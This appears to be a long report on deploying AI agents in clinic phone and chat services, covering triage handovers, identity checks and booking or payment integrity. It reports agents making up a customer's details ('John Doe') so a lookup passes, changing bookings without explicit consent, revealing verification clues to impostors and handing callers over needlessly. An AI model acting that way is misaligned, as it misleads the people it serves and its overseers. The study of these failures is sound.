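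The study also tested what triggers the banner with a suicide crisis line that ChatGPT Health displays in some conversations. The banner appeared in only four of 14 cases in which patients described suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 variations of the case, but when the researchers added normal blood test results, it appeared in none. A clinic can copy this method by adding irrelevant good news to its urgent test calls and checking that the agent still hands over to a person.

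*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), published by the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, adds that they tested the tool at a single point in time and that updates may change its performance.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then showed how much the result depends on the form of the answer. They ran the basic version of each case through six other models but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. On the same four emergency cases, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50 percent if the models could answer freely and 21 percent if they had to choose one letter. Free answers did better in an earlier experiment with the researchers' own asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could write freely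 and in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

Every error in the free answers was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring scale had no separate category for. A physician who checked a sample thought this advice was appropriate. Across all 60 cases, about 60 percent of free answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had not yet checked, such as blood sugar. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies.

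These results are less alarming for a clinic agent that only has to decide whether to involve a nurse. All 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, and all those missed in the free answers, still received advice to see a doctor within two days. A rule that sent every case given that advice straight to a nurse would have caught them all, if the nurse answered quickly.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* also found misses, in answers to questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even ChatGPT-5.5 missed 8 percent, compared with 5 percent for the invented classifier. With only 50 responses, ChatGPT-5.5's true error rate could be as high as 17 percent.

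A system that uses fixed questions instead of a model can still miss emergencies. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the British health service's rule-based online symptom checker, NHS 111, recognised four of five emergencies, while ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five. The checker missed an eye emergency but advised speaking to a nurse, who could still have corrected the mistake. Both models also rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. Five cases are too few to show which approach is better.

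### Customers who leave early and customers who stay

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the largest recent test of handovers outside medicine. It tested 20 models with simulated customers in 132 customer-service cases for an online shop. In 34 cases the policy required the agent to escalate. To pass, an agent had to make the right decision, look up the required facts first and enter the escalation with a tool call, rather than just promise to escalate.

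Fourteen of the models took the test under the same conditions. On average, they completed 68.8 percent of conversations in the 34 escalation cases. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 96.3 percent, and the worst, MiniMax M3, which ran with its reasoning switched off, completed 17.1 percent. Most models rarely made the wrong decision. Across all 132 cases, the most common fault was skipping a required lookup or doing it too late.

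Completion in the escalation cases fell from 71.6 to 47.7 percent when some simulated customers said "never mind" as soon as the agent refused their request, before it had taken a callback number and notified the manager. The agent had usually made the right decision, but the customer had already left. A clinic can reduce this problem by having the agent enter the handover before it refuses the request. On a phone call, the software often already has the caller's number.

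Other customers got what they wanted and then asked why the problem had occurred. The agent usually couldn't see the cause and offered a manager, although the policy didn't provide for one. Of these conversations, 31.2 percent ended in such a needless handover, compared with 3.8 percent for neutral customers. In one case that Deng and colleagues followed across all 20 models, 17 handed the customer over and three answered from the information they had.

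Deng and colleagues chose customer types that had changed the outcome in a pilot, so the scores don't represent customer service in general. The customers were also simulated, and they typed rather than spoke. The test ends when the agent notifies the manager, so it can't show whether anyone calls back.

### EMMA, the receptionist some callers could not get past

EMMA is an AI receptionist that QuantumLoopAI sells to GP (family doctor) surgeries in Britain. According to NDTV's *Meet Emma, the AI receptionist who answers calls for one million patients*, a practice in Doncaster now uses it to greet callers. Healthwatch Doncaster, one of England's official patient watchdogs, explains in *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) that such a system answers at once, asks why the patient is ringing and sends a written request to the surgery, where staff decide what to do. Every successful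 call therefore ends with staff reading the request, so the main danger is that a caller's request never reaches them.

Judith Butterfield, who is 71 and recovering from a stroke, told the BBC that she couldn't make the AI receptionist EMMA understand her. Digital Trends reports that the stroke had left her speech fragmented and weakened her right side. EMMA asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the phone with only one hand. It also failed to understand her name. After several attempts to book an appointment, she registered with another practice, and the surgery has since withdrawn EMMA. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* adds that Healthwatch Rotherham found the system handled regional accents and speech impediments poorly.

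QuantumLoopAI replied that it trains EMMA on a wide range of accents, that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, that practices can route certain patients directly to reception, and that more than 90 percent of patients report an improvement. Even if all of this is true, it may not help Butterfield, because a spoken request for a person has to pass through the same speech recognition that failed on her name. A small group of patients could also be unable to get through at all while more than 90 percent report an improvement, especially if the company surveyed mainly people who finished their calls.

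Healthwatch Doncaster found that surgeries can change much of what frustrates their patients, including how many times a caller must ask for a person, which words trigger a transfer, and what happens when the caller has no smartphone or internet. Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to reception, but almost no patients know about it, and some surgeries accept requests to join it only by email or online form. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones recounts that he too had to use an online form to get around EMMA when he wanted to question his West London surgery about it. The surgery has since given two months' notice that it will stop using the system.

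People mostly contact Healthwatch when something has gone wrong, so its report can't show how common these failures are. It also describes many patients, especially younger ones, who prefer the system to a telephone queue. A practice manager in Barnsley wanted to stop using hers early on, but after six months she said she would choose it again. Some surgeries adopted these systems because patients couldn't get through or because the surgery couldn't recruit receptionists, and handing callers over to a person doesn't help them if nobody has time to answer.

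Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) quotes a patient with learning difficulties and speech problems who tried to order a prescription through an AI system that couldn't understand them. A clinic therefore needs at least one route to a person that doesn't depend on the agent understanding the caller. A caller could press zero, and the system could transfer anyone who stays silent or fails twice to give a name. One patient told Healthwatch Doncaster that she had failed to make herself understood in four separate calls, so the system should count failures across calls from the same number.

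The law gives such callers only partial protection. The Next Web notes that since 2016 the NHS Accessible Information Standard has required practices to identify and meet patients' communication needs. Healthwatch Doncaster reminds surgeries of their duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled patients, but the local NHS board can't order a surgery to switch a system off. California's AB 3030 requires a notice with instructions for reaching a person but doesn't guarantee a prompt answer. The GDPR's right to human intervention would do little for a caller who can't make herself understood, because the agent hasn't decided anything about her.

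### How many handovers are too many

The case for handing over freely is that a patient can die if the agent misses an emergency, while a needless handover takes only a few minutes. Some clinicians told Healthwatch Doncaster that asking for a person once should be enough.

The argument against handing over every doubtful call is that clinics are short of staff. Patients would return to the queue that the clinic bought the agent to shorten, and urgent patients would wait there too. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 65 percent of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department and told most to book a routine appointment they didn't need, but the extra appointments would add noticeably to a busy clinic's workload.

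Whether a handover is excessive also depends on the policy. Deng and colleagues count it as an error when the agent passes a satisfied customer to a manager just because she asks what went wrong. A shop may agree, but a clinic might want a person to find out why a patient's appointment disappeared, and the same handover would then be correct.

A single target for the handover rate hides these differences. The clinic would do better to set no limit on handovers for danger signs or requests for a person, and to reduce the others by improving the policy, the tools and the agent's questions. It should be wary of rewarding the agent or its supplier for keeping calls away from staff, because a caller who hangs up in frustration then counts as a success. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain whom the system repeatedly failed to understand. She was told to go to the emergency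 department and hung up, and the surgery's figures recorded the call as answered.

### Testing the handover from end to end

A test that stops when the agent says "I'll put you through" measures only whether the agent detects urgent calls. Suppose the agent detects 95 percent of them, a nurse answers 90 percent of the detected calls in time, and the note she receives mentions the danger sign in 98 percent of the calls she answers. Out of 50 urgent callers, about 42 get the help they need. The agent missed only two or three of the other eight.

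The clinic should measure the time from the caller's first mention of the problem until a person who can deal with it responds. The average can mislead, because 49 callers who wait one minute and one who waits ten hours have an average wait of about 13 minutes. A better approach is to set a limit for each trigger, perhaps two minutes for a danger sign and one working day for a billing question, and report how many handovers exceed it. That count should include callers who give up while waiting. According to Healthwatch Doncaster, almost no surgery currently counts them.

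The person who takes over also needs to know what has happened so far. For the Monday call, the nurse needs the caller's own words about her chest, the fact that she takes a blood thinner, and a number to ring. She also needs to know whether the agent has moved the scan or taken the deposit, so that nobody does it again. An agent's summary can leave out a detail that matters. A patient quoted by Healthwatch North Yorkshire said that information entered into an AI triage system had several times failed to reach the GP, who then missed things. Testers can check for missing details by giving the nurse only the handover note, asking her what she would do next, and comparing her answer with what she would do after hearing the whole call.

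Many handovers will come at night and on weekends, when the agent is most useful and staff are hardest to reach. Testers should call at these times without warning staff, and identify themselves as soon as someone answers so that they don't hold up a real patient. Some test calls should go unanswered on purpose. If nobody picks up within a set time, the agent should try the next person on the list. If it still can't reach anyone, it should tell the caller so plainly and explain where to get help now. If nobody at the clinic can take an urgent handover at 3 a.m., the agent should say so at the start of the call and direct emergencies to 911 before it offers to move an appointment.

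## Checking who is asking and what they may do

Before the agent moves the Monday evening caller's scan, it has to find the right patient record. It then has to authenticate the caller as that patient and check that she is authorised to make this request. A patient may move her own scan, for example, but may not raise her own dose. If the caller is a parent, a carer or assistant software, the clinic also has to confirm delegation, meaning that the patient or the law lets them act for her.

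Receptionists often try to establish who is calling and what they may do by asking for a name and date of birth. That is enough for most calls, but some callers who answer correctly still shouldn't get what they ask for.

### Callers who know the right answers

Suppose a daughter rings to move her father's scan because she drives him to the hospital. She knows his date of birth and address, so she would pass the check even if she never said who she was, and the clinic would log the call as his. Most clinics would want to let her move the scan, but it is much less clear that she should hear the result. The clinic therefore needs a list of the people each patient has named and what each may do. If her father has named nobody, the agent can take the request without confirming that he has a scan, then text him to ask whether he agrees.

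An estranged husband may know his wife's date of birth, her mother's maiden name and the name of her first pet. More questions of this kind won't stop him, because he has had years to learn the answers. The clinic has to ask for something he doesn't have, such as a code sent to her phone.

Two patients with the same name and birth date can both pass an identity check honestly, and the agent may still open the wrong record. Such matches are rare in a small clinic but not in a large health system. If 2,000 patients are named Maria Garcia, they form about two million pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 days, roughly 90 of those pairs share a birth date.

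Whether an agent notices a second matching patient depends largely on what its lookup tool shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave 36 older agents tasks such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations fit that name. When the search listed both, the agents went ahead in 20 percent of runs. When it showed one reservation but gave the total as two, they went ahead in 54 percent. When it showed only the first, they went ahead in 79 percent, about as often as when only one reservation existed.

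The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead when the search listed or counted the second reservation. When it showed only the first, they went ahead in at least 93 percent of runs. A better model can't fix this, since Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can't look up anything that distinguishes one matching record from two, it will act equally often in both cases until it asks a question. Among 18 agents that reliably acted when there was one record, having the user add "there is only one" raised the rate of going ahead from 65 to 78 percent, even though the search had counted two.

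Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to τ-bench's shop. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Requiring the lookup to match the street as well kept task completion close to its level before the second customer was added. This works for customers who tell the truth and know which street the shop has on file, so someone who has just moved may fail the check. A clinic could have its lookup return a record only when the caller's details match exactly one patient, and include pairs of patients with nearly identical details in the release test.

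### What American health law requires

A US clinic must verify who is asking for health information and whether that person has the authority to receive it, unless it already knows both. This rule is section 164.514(h) of the federal health privacy regulations (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*). Moore's 2013 guide, *Verifying the Identity and Authority of a Person*, separates these two checks from working out which provision of the regulations applies.

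The regulations let the clinic choose its verification method. Official guidance, as summarised by the law firm Farrell Fritz, requires "reasonable steps" but no particular form of verification. Asking for a name and date of birth may therefore be lawful in some cases, though it wouldn't stop the estranged husband.

The rule is looser for relatives who help with a patient's care. It exempts disclosures under section 164.510, which gives the patient an opportunity to agree or object (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The clinic may rely on its professional judgment for these disclosures, so a receptionist who knows the family can tell the patient's daughter when the scan is. A language model's output probably doesn't count as professional judgment, and a clinic shouldn't design its agent on the assumption that it does. Staff can exercise that judgment in advance by recording what the daughter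 may do, so that the agent only has to follow a list.

Section 164.514(h) covers disclosures and doesn't directly determine who may change a booking. But an agent that changes a booking usually discloses some information. Telling a patient's daughter "I've moved your father's biopsy" discloses more than telling her "the appointment is now on Tuesday at 10:20". The same section requires clinics to limit routine disclosures to what is reasonably necessary, which in this case is the time and place.

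### Ways to check, and how they fail

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the US government's rules for proving identity online. NIST (2025) released the fourth revision, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. The rules are for government systems, but a private clinic can use them as a benchmark.

Knowledge questions ask for facts such as a first pet's name. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that NIST stopped accepting them because the answers are often private but not secret. People also give the same answers on many websites, so a thief who steals them from one site can use them on another. Honest people can also fail the check, for instance by saying "Central High" when the record has "Central High School".

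A one-time code shows that the caller can read messages on the patient's phone. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* calls for at least six digits, a single use and a limit of ten minutes. It also caps consecutive failed attempts at 100, which gives someone guessing at random about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The greater dangers are that someone tricks the patient into sharing the code or takes over her phone number. NIST therefore classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", so an organisation using them must assess and accept the risk. It does not allow codes sent by email for this purpose. In its rules for enrolling people, NIST recommends checking whether a number has recently moved to a new user or device.

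A code also fails if the estranged couple still share a phone. NIST advises against banning shared phones, because many families depend on them.

If the patient starts a chat after logging in to the clinic's portal, the login identifies her record, so the agent doesn't need to ask who she is. This is usually the best everyday method, but it fails if she leaves the portal open on a shared tablet or gives someone her password. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) states that its rules are not intended to protect against willing sharing. A daughter who logs in with her father's password passes every check. The clinic can make this less common by making it easy for him to give her her own account. If a patient phones, the agent can text her a link to the login page, but this works only if she has a smartphone.

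Voice recognition compares the caller's voice with a stored recording. It would suit a phone agent, but software can now convincingly copy a voice from a short sample, and a stroke or a bad cold can change the real one. NIST forbids voice comparison and allows other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only together with a physical device. These biometrics must accept at most one impostor in 10,000 and should reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine users.

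### Matching the check to the action

Temoshok and colleagues define three levels of assurance. Level 1 requires one proof, such as a password or a code. Level 2 requires two different kinds, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Level 3 also requires two, including a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the device. Federal agencies must use at least level 2 when they make personal information available online. A name and date of birth aren't among the permitted methods even at level 1, so the checks used in many phone calls to clinics don't meet any of the three levels.

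Requiring level 2 for every call would be excessive, so a clinic could base the check for each action on what an impostor could do with it, as in the following example.

| Action | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving opening hours | None | Anyone may know them |
| Rescheduling a routine visit | Details that fit exactly one record, then a text to the patient | She can correct a mistake |
| Refunding $50 | The same, with the money returned only to the card that paid | An impostor gains nothing |
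| Cancelling a scarce slot | A code sent to the phone on file | Another patient may take the slot within minutes |
| Giving a test result or refilling a prescription | Level 2 | The clinic can't take back a disclosure or a swallowed tablet |
| Changing a phone number, address or password | Level 2, with a notice to the old contact details | Whoever controls these can pass later checks |

During one phone call, a caller's requests can move further down this table. A caller who asks when the clinic opens needs no check, but if she then asks for her biopsy result, the agent should have her log in and enter a code, however friendly the conversation has been. Temoshok and colleagues call this step-up authentication.

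Proof of identity should also expire. At level 2, the guidelines recommend ending a session after an hour without activity, or after 24 hours regardless of activity. A phone call probably needs a much shorter limit, because a caller can hand the phone to somebody else and the software may not detect the change.

### Keeping the lock outside the model

As with the limit on charges, the clinic should enforce the identity check in a separate program rather than rely on the agent's instructions. If the caller passes, the program opens a session and records whose data the session covers, how strong the check was and when the session expires. When the agent tries to read a result or move an appointment, the tool checks the session record, not the conversation. Without a valid session, the tool blocks the request, even if the caller claims to be a doctor or tells the agent to disregard its instructions.

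Hinge Health, which offers patients AI-based support, uses a similar order. Its head of AI, Rashi Agrawal, says in AI Engineer's *Guardrails First* (2026) that ordinary code runs before the model on every turn of a conversation, and that the security boundary is authentication, not a prompt. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a non-peer-reviewed preprint by an expert taskforce on voice agents in healthcare, is compatible with this view. It lists identity verification among the safeguards for data, separately from those for the agent's behaviour.

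The tool must take the patient's identity from the session, not from the model, which can invent one. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes a simulated shop customer who asked to change a delivery address but hesitated to give personal details. The agent, running on the small model GPT-OSS-20B, entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The lookup tool accepted them and opened an account, and the test scored the conversation as a success. Shortcuts like this made up more than 93 percent of the model's safety violations in the shop tasks. Larger models may invent details less often, but a lookup tool that accepts whatever the model enters still doesn't verify identity.

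The model also shouldn't see the record until the caller's identity has been verified. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on 3,300 simulated calls to a bank. The agents could look up an account to check the caller's answers but were not supposed to reveal anything until the answers matched. They were good at refusing to act for unverified callers but worse at keeping information from them. An agent would correctly refuse a request but still tell the caller which answer was wrong, which is useful to an impostor. If a separate program checked the answers and returned only "verified" or "not verified", the model couldn't reveal which answer was wrong or what the record contained.

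Models are poorly suited to comparing details. In the simulated shop in *KC-Bench* (2026), agents missed conflicts between a customer's credentials and the shop's records. They were no better at catching them when the name and email address had nothing in common than when the two looked alike, which suggests that they weren't really comparing them. *KC-Bench* recommends enforcing identity and permission checks in the tools. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) took this approach in a test of 14 voice agents on calls to an energy company, using code to block access to customer records until the caller had passed the checks. The agents usually respected the block, but they often failed to make the account changes that callers needed.

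These results, like the Princeton study's counts of missing identity checks, come from simulations, so they don't show how often impostors get past the agents that clinics use today. A lock also can't make up for a weak check. If the program asks only for a date of birth, it will open the wife's record whenever her estranged husband gives that date.

### Impostors let in and patients turned away

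An identity check can accept an impostor (false acceptance) or turn away a genuine caller (false rejection). Suppose a health system receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them from impostors. A check that wrongly accepts 2 percent of impostors and wrongly rejects 3 percent of genuine callers would expose two accounts and turn away about 3,000 patients.

The check would reject about 3,100 callers, of whom 97 percent are genuine. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and the agent should respond as it would to a patient with a problem. A stricter check that halves false acceptance to 1 percent and doubles false rejection to 6 percent would protect one more account but turn away another 3,000 patients. If each of them needs a $6 handover to staff, protecting that one account costs $18,000. This may be worth paying if the account holds an HIV test result, but not if an impostor could only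 reschedule a skin check.

The 2 percent figure also depends on who the impostors are. If 20 of the 100 are relatives who know every answer, all 20 will pass a check based on knowledge, along with one or two of the other 80. An impostor with a 2 percent chance of passing on each independent attempt has an 18 percent chance of passing at least once in ten, so the software should count failures for each account across calls.

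By the 3/n rule, the clinic needs about 150 test calls from impostors, with none accepted, to show that the false acceptance rate is below 2 percent. Some testers should play a patient's ex-husband and have all the facts he would know. The clinic should report their results separately, because a low false acceptance rate for strangers is weak evidence that the agent would reject an ex-husband.

#### Who pays for false rejection

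When the agent wrongly turns a patient away, most of the harm falls on her. She waits, calls again or goes without her refill, and the clinic may count her call as one that staff didn't have to answer. Some groups are also wrongly rejected more often than others. If 2,000 of the 100,000 calls come from people with speech impairments, and the check rejects half of them but only 2 percent of everyone else, the overall false rejection rate is still about 3 percent.

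Judith Butterfield's case is worrying because EMMA could not understand her name after her stroke, so she had no chance to prove who she was. Other patients likely to be wrongly rejected include those who have just moved or changed their name, those who have no mobile phone, and those whose carers speak for them. A clinic should measure false rejection separately for each of these groups before it lets the agent turn anyone away.

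Suspicious agents can make the problem worse. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an email and correctly identified it as an attempt to manipulate them. When the tester offered other proof, including a photograph and answers to personal questions, both agents dismissed it, and neither seriously considered that the sender might be genuine. They were right to refuse, but they would have treated a patient who had lost her phone the same way. The agents checked identities through the same platforms an attacker might have taken over, and they often had no trusted outsider to ask.

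Patients therefore need another way to prove who they are. NIST requires alternatives to codes sent by phone and to biometrics, and a complaints route that people can easily find. A clinic can let patients confirm their identity with staff or in person. Staff must apply the same standard as the agent, because otherwise an impostor who fails the automated check can try again with a busy and sympathetic receptionist.

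### When the caller is software

A patient may soon ask her own AI assistant to find a better time for her scan, and the assistant will contact the clinic's agent. If she gave the assistant her password, the clinic could not tell the assistant from her or limit what it does.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a patient to give her AI assistant limited permission that she can withdraw. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without knowing her airline password. The patient first logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is, and registers her assistant there. She then signs a delegation token, a digital permission that links her identity to the assistant's and limits what it may do and for how long. The clinic checks that the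 token is valid before letting the assistant use any tool. For example, a token might let the assistant move appointments at this clinic until the end of December but not read test results. The patient can revoke the token without changing her password.

The token can also describe the assistant's limitations. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose text-only AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything a doctor can, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the written notes alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With a token showing that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have asked for a person to review the recording.

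Patients can easily write limits in plain language, but South and colleagues consider such limits too unreliable to use alone. If a patient writes "Don't share anything sensitive", she could mean only her diagnosis or her address too. They suggest that a language model turn her instructions into exact rules, which she reviews and ordinary software enforces. The software could ask her about any case the rules don't cover, but people who receive too many such requests start approving them without reading. The framework is a proposal, and they leave open how accurately a model would turn instructions into rules.

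Knowing which company's assistant is calling doesn't establish that the patient sent it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested how displayed identities influence AI agents. Proving that the identities were genuine increased the harm in every setup, because it made them more credible without limiting what they could do. A clinic's agent could likewise trust an assistant too much because it comes from a well-known company.

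Several companies are already building parts of such a system for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Visa protocol that identifies assistants to merchants and a Google protocol that uses signed payment instructions. The paper proposes checking an agent's authority each time a service relies on it, then issuing a credential that works only once. Otherwise, a clinic that last checked at nine might still act on requests from a patient's assistant at one, even if she withdrew permission at noon.

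*Provable Authority* also proposes using the same record of who may do what for both software and human delegates. A clinic could add software to its list of named relatives, so that the father's entry covers both his daughter and his software assistant, each with its own limits and expiry date. An assistant that isn't on the list should get only what the agent would tell any unverified caller, and the agent can text the patient to ask whether to add it.

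## Making sure a booking or payment happens once and correctly

Once the agent has established that the Monday evening caller may move her scan, the clinic still has to move it correctly. The change involves a calendar, a card payment and a spoken reply, and any one of these can fail even if the other two succeed. Transaction integrity has five requirements.

| Requirement | Example of a failure |
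|---|---|
| The details match what the caller agreed to | She agrees to Tuesday at 10:20, and the agent books Thursday at 10:20 |
| All parts succeed or none do | The calendar releases her old slot, then rejects the new booking, so she has no scan |
| Repeating a request has no further effect | The clinic's software sends the $50 charge again, and she pays $100 |
| The slot and price are still valid at the moment of commitment | Another patient takes the slot while she looks for her card |
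| The agent reports what really happened | The bank declines her card, and the agent thanks her for the payment |

Within a single database, software routinely groups several changes into one transaction and cancels them all if any of them fails. But the clinic's calendar and the payment company's records are separate systems, so no single transaction covers both. The clinic has to get nearly the same effect by carrying out the steps in a careful order.

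### Moving the scan, step by step

1. The agent reads the calendar and finds a free slot on Tuesday at 10:20.
2. It asks the booking system for a hold, which reserves the slot for this patient for ten minutes. She keeps her Thursday slot for now.
3. It states the details: which scan, where, Tuesday at 10:20, a $50 deposit on her card, and the loss of her Thursday slot.
4. It asks whether to go ahead and waits for a clear yes. The software stores her answer together with the exact details.
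5. A program rechecks whatever may have changed since, such as whether the hold is still valid and the deposit is still $50.
6. The program commits the change. It charges the card, then books Tuesday and releases Thursday in one database transaction. The payment request carries an idempotency key, a label by which the payment company can recognise a repeat.
7. The program reads the new records back from the calendar and the payment company.
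8. The agent tells the caller what those records show.

The language model handles the conversation, but an ordinary program does the rechecking, committing and reading back. The program takes the time and amount from the stored confirmation, so the model cannot change them after the caller has said yes. This would stop many of the wrong charges and refunds that were the most common violation in the Princeton study. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) describes a similar pattern, called a staged commit, in which the agent proposes changes, the system keeps them pending, and a separate process (a person or an automated check) carries them out.

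A two-minute hold may expire while an older patient reads out her card number, but with an hour-long hold, callers who hang up will block slots that other patients want. The agent should hold only one slot at a time, because holding five while the caller thinks makes the calendar look full to everyone else. If the hold expires before the caller agrees, the program should refuse to commit, and the agent should try for a new hold or offer another time.

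### When the payment company's reply gets lost

Suppose the call goes well until the payment. The payment company takes the $50, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the clinic. After 30 seconds, the clinic's program records a timeout, which doesn't show whether the charge succeeded, the charge failed or the request never arrived.

If the program resends the request without an idempotency key, the payment company treats it as a new request for $50 and charges the card a second time. This time the reply arrives, the program moves the appointment, and the agent says, "You've paid your $50 deposit." Every record the agent can see supports that statement, and the patient discovers the second charge on her bank statement.

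With a key, the program resends the request with the same key. If the payment company has already handled that request, it returns the original result without charging again. The program then moves the appointment, and the patient pays the $50 only once. If the first request never arrived, the payment company carries out the second.

If a clinic takes 10,000 deposits a year and loses the reply to one in every 500 successful charges, retrying those charges without an idempotency key will charge 20 patients twice.

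The post on tianpan.co suggests deriving the key from the agent's run and step number. This works for a retry within the same call, but a patient who hears only silence may hang up and ring again. The second call is a new run with a new key, so the payment company charges her again. A key that identifies the purchase itself, such as the deposit for moving appointment 4471 to Tuesday at 10:20, covers both calls. But if the key contains only the patient's name and the date, the payment company will treat the deposit for a second scan on the same day as a repeat and never collect it.

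Some systems don't accept keys. For example, an agent that clicks through a website usually can't attach one to the "Pay" button. After a timeout, it should check the account for the order before clicking again. If the agent can't find out what happened, the clinic should mark the payment as unconfirmed and pass it to staff. The agent can tell the caller that it doesn't yet know whether her card was charged, ask her not to pay again, and say when somebody will let her know.

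### When only half of the change succeeds

The payment can also go through when the booking fails, perhaps because the hold ran out during those 30 seconds. The clinic can then refund the $50. This is a compensating step, a new action that offsets the first one, and it's needed because the clinic can't erase a charge from another company's records. The refund needs its own idempotency key, or a lost reply could cause the clinic to refund her twice.

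Compensation rarely puts everything back as it was. The refund may take several days, and a patient with little money in her account may miss another payment in the meantime. Many card systems let a business reserve an amount and collect it later. The clinic could reserve the $50, book the new slot and then collect the money. If the booking failed, it would release the $50 and have nothing to refund.

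When an agent moves an appointment, the program should release the old slot only in the same database transaction that books the new one. Otherwise, the patient could lose the old slot without getting the new one. If someone else has already taken the old slot, the clinic can only apologise or put the patient first on the waiting list.

If the clinic texts a patient "Your scan is now on Tuesday" and the booking then fails, it can send a correction, but by then she may have cancelled her lift for the original Thursday appointment or changed when she takes her tablets. The clinic should send the text only after reading back the new records to confirm the booking.

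Compensating steps, such as refunds, can fail too. The program needs a list of unfinished transactions that it keeps retrying, and a time limit after which a person takes over. Otherwise, a failed refund leaves the patient without her appointment or her $50, and the clinic may not find out until she complains.

### Testing by breaking things on purpose

A clinic could run thousands of ordinary test calls without ever losing a reply at the wrong moment, so testers have to cause the failures themselves. The Monday call sends three requests that change something: the hold, the charge and the booking. For each one, testers can make the request fail before it takes effect, lose the reply after it takes effect, and deliver the request twice, which gives nine cases. Because ordinary software handles these requests, testing the nine cases is more informative than running hundreds of calls in which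 nothing breaks.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a more formal version of this method to test software that authorises an agent's actions while it works. The paper lists deliberate faults, each with a minimal example and the reason the software should give for rejecting it. Some faults concern idempotency or the link between a reservation and the commitment that follows from it, and others concern which version of a policy or record applies. A clinic could run a similar test by trying to commit one patient's booking using another patient's hold. Checking the reason for each rejection matters because the software may reject a faulty request only because of an unrelated error, such as a wrongly formatted date, and would accept the same fault if the date were correct.

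### Asking the customer before each change

Software can carry out a request correctly even when the request itself is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues, whose work on τ-bench showed how much wrong write actions matter, built a safeguard called SABER to catch such requests. In their example, a customer wants to change a flight, but her ticket doesn't allow changes. Without SABER, the agent cancels her booking, although she never wanted that. With SABER, a second language model first turns the proposed tool call into a plain sentence and asks her to confirm it. She says no and keeps her flight.

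Lookups go ahead without a question. Only 14 to 18 percent of the agents' steps changed anything, so SABER interrupts the customer in about one turn in six. In the airline tasks, one write action too many or too few cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96 percent, whereas one lookup too many or too few cut them by 19 percent. (The paper's abstract gives maximum cuts of 92 percent for airline tasks and 96 percent for retail, but its regression results show the reverse.)

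SABER also repeats the relevant rules to the agent just before a write action and retrieves only the relevant parts of a long conversation. The percentage of tasks completed on a corrected version of τ-bench changed as follows.

| Model | Airline without SABER | Airline with SABER | Retail without SABER | Retail with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5 | 78.2 | 66.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
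| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 81.0 |

The gains were largest for the weakest model, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse in the retail tasks. Confirmation accounts for only part of the improvement. With Qwen3 in the airline tasks, reminders alone raised success from 58 to 68 percent, confirmation alone to about 69 percent, and both together to about 79 percent. In the retail tasks, either one alone did better than both together.

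The simulated customers didn't get bored or distracted, so they probably caught more mistakes than real patients would. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may gain less. Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, presented the study as a poster at a 2026 workshop.

After the customer replies, SABER carries out the agent's next action without asking again. This prevents endless rounds of confirmation, but the next action may differ from the one the customer approved. A clinic should have its program compare the two and block the booking or payment if the date, place or amount has changed.

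### Confirmation over the phone

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice agents handle such rules. A simulated caller went through 213 scenarios with each of 12 voice systems, repeating each scenario five times. The scenarios covered an airline, an IT help desk and a personnel service for healthcare workers. The airline's instructions resemble what a clinic might write. Before any change, the agent must explain the fees, any effect on refunds and what the caller gives up, then get explicit confirmation. At the end, it must summarise what it changed.

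An AI judge found at least one policy violation in 61 percent of conversations. Common violations included changing something without the caller's explicit permission, though Bogavelli and colleagues don't give a separate rate for this. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

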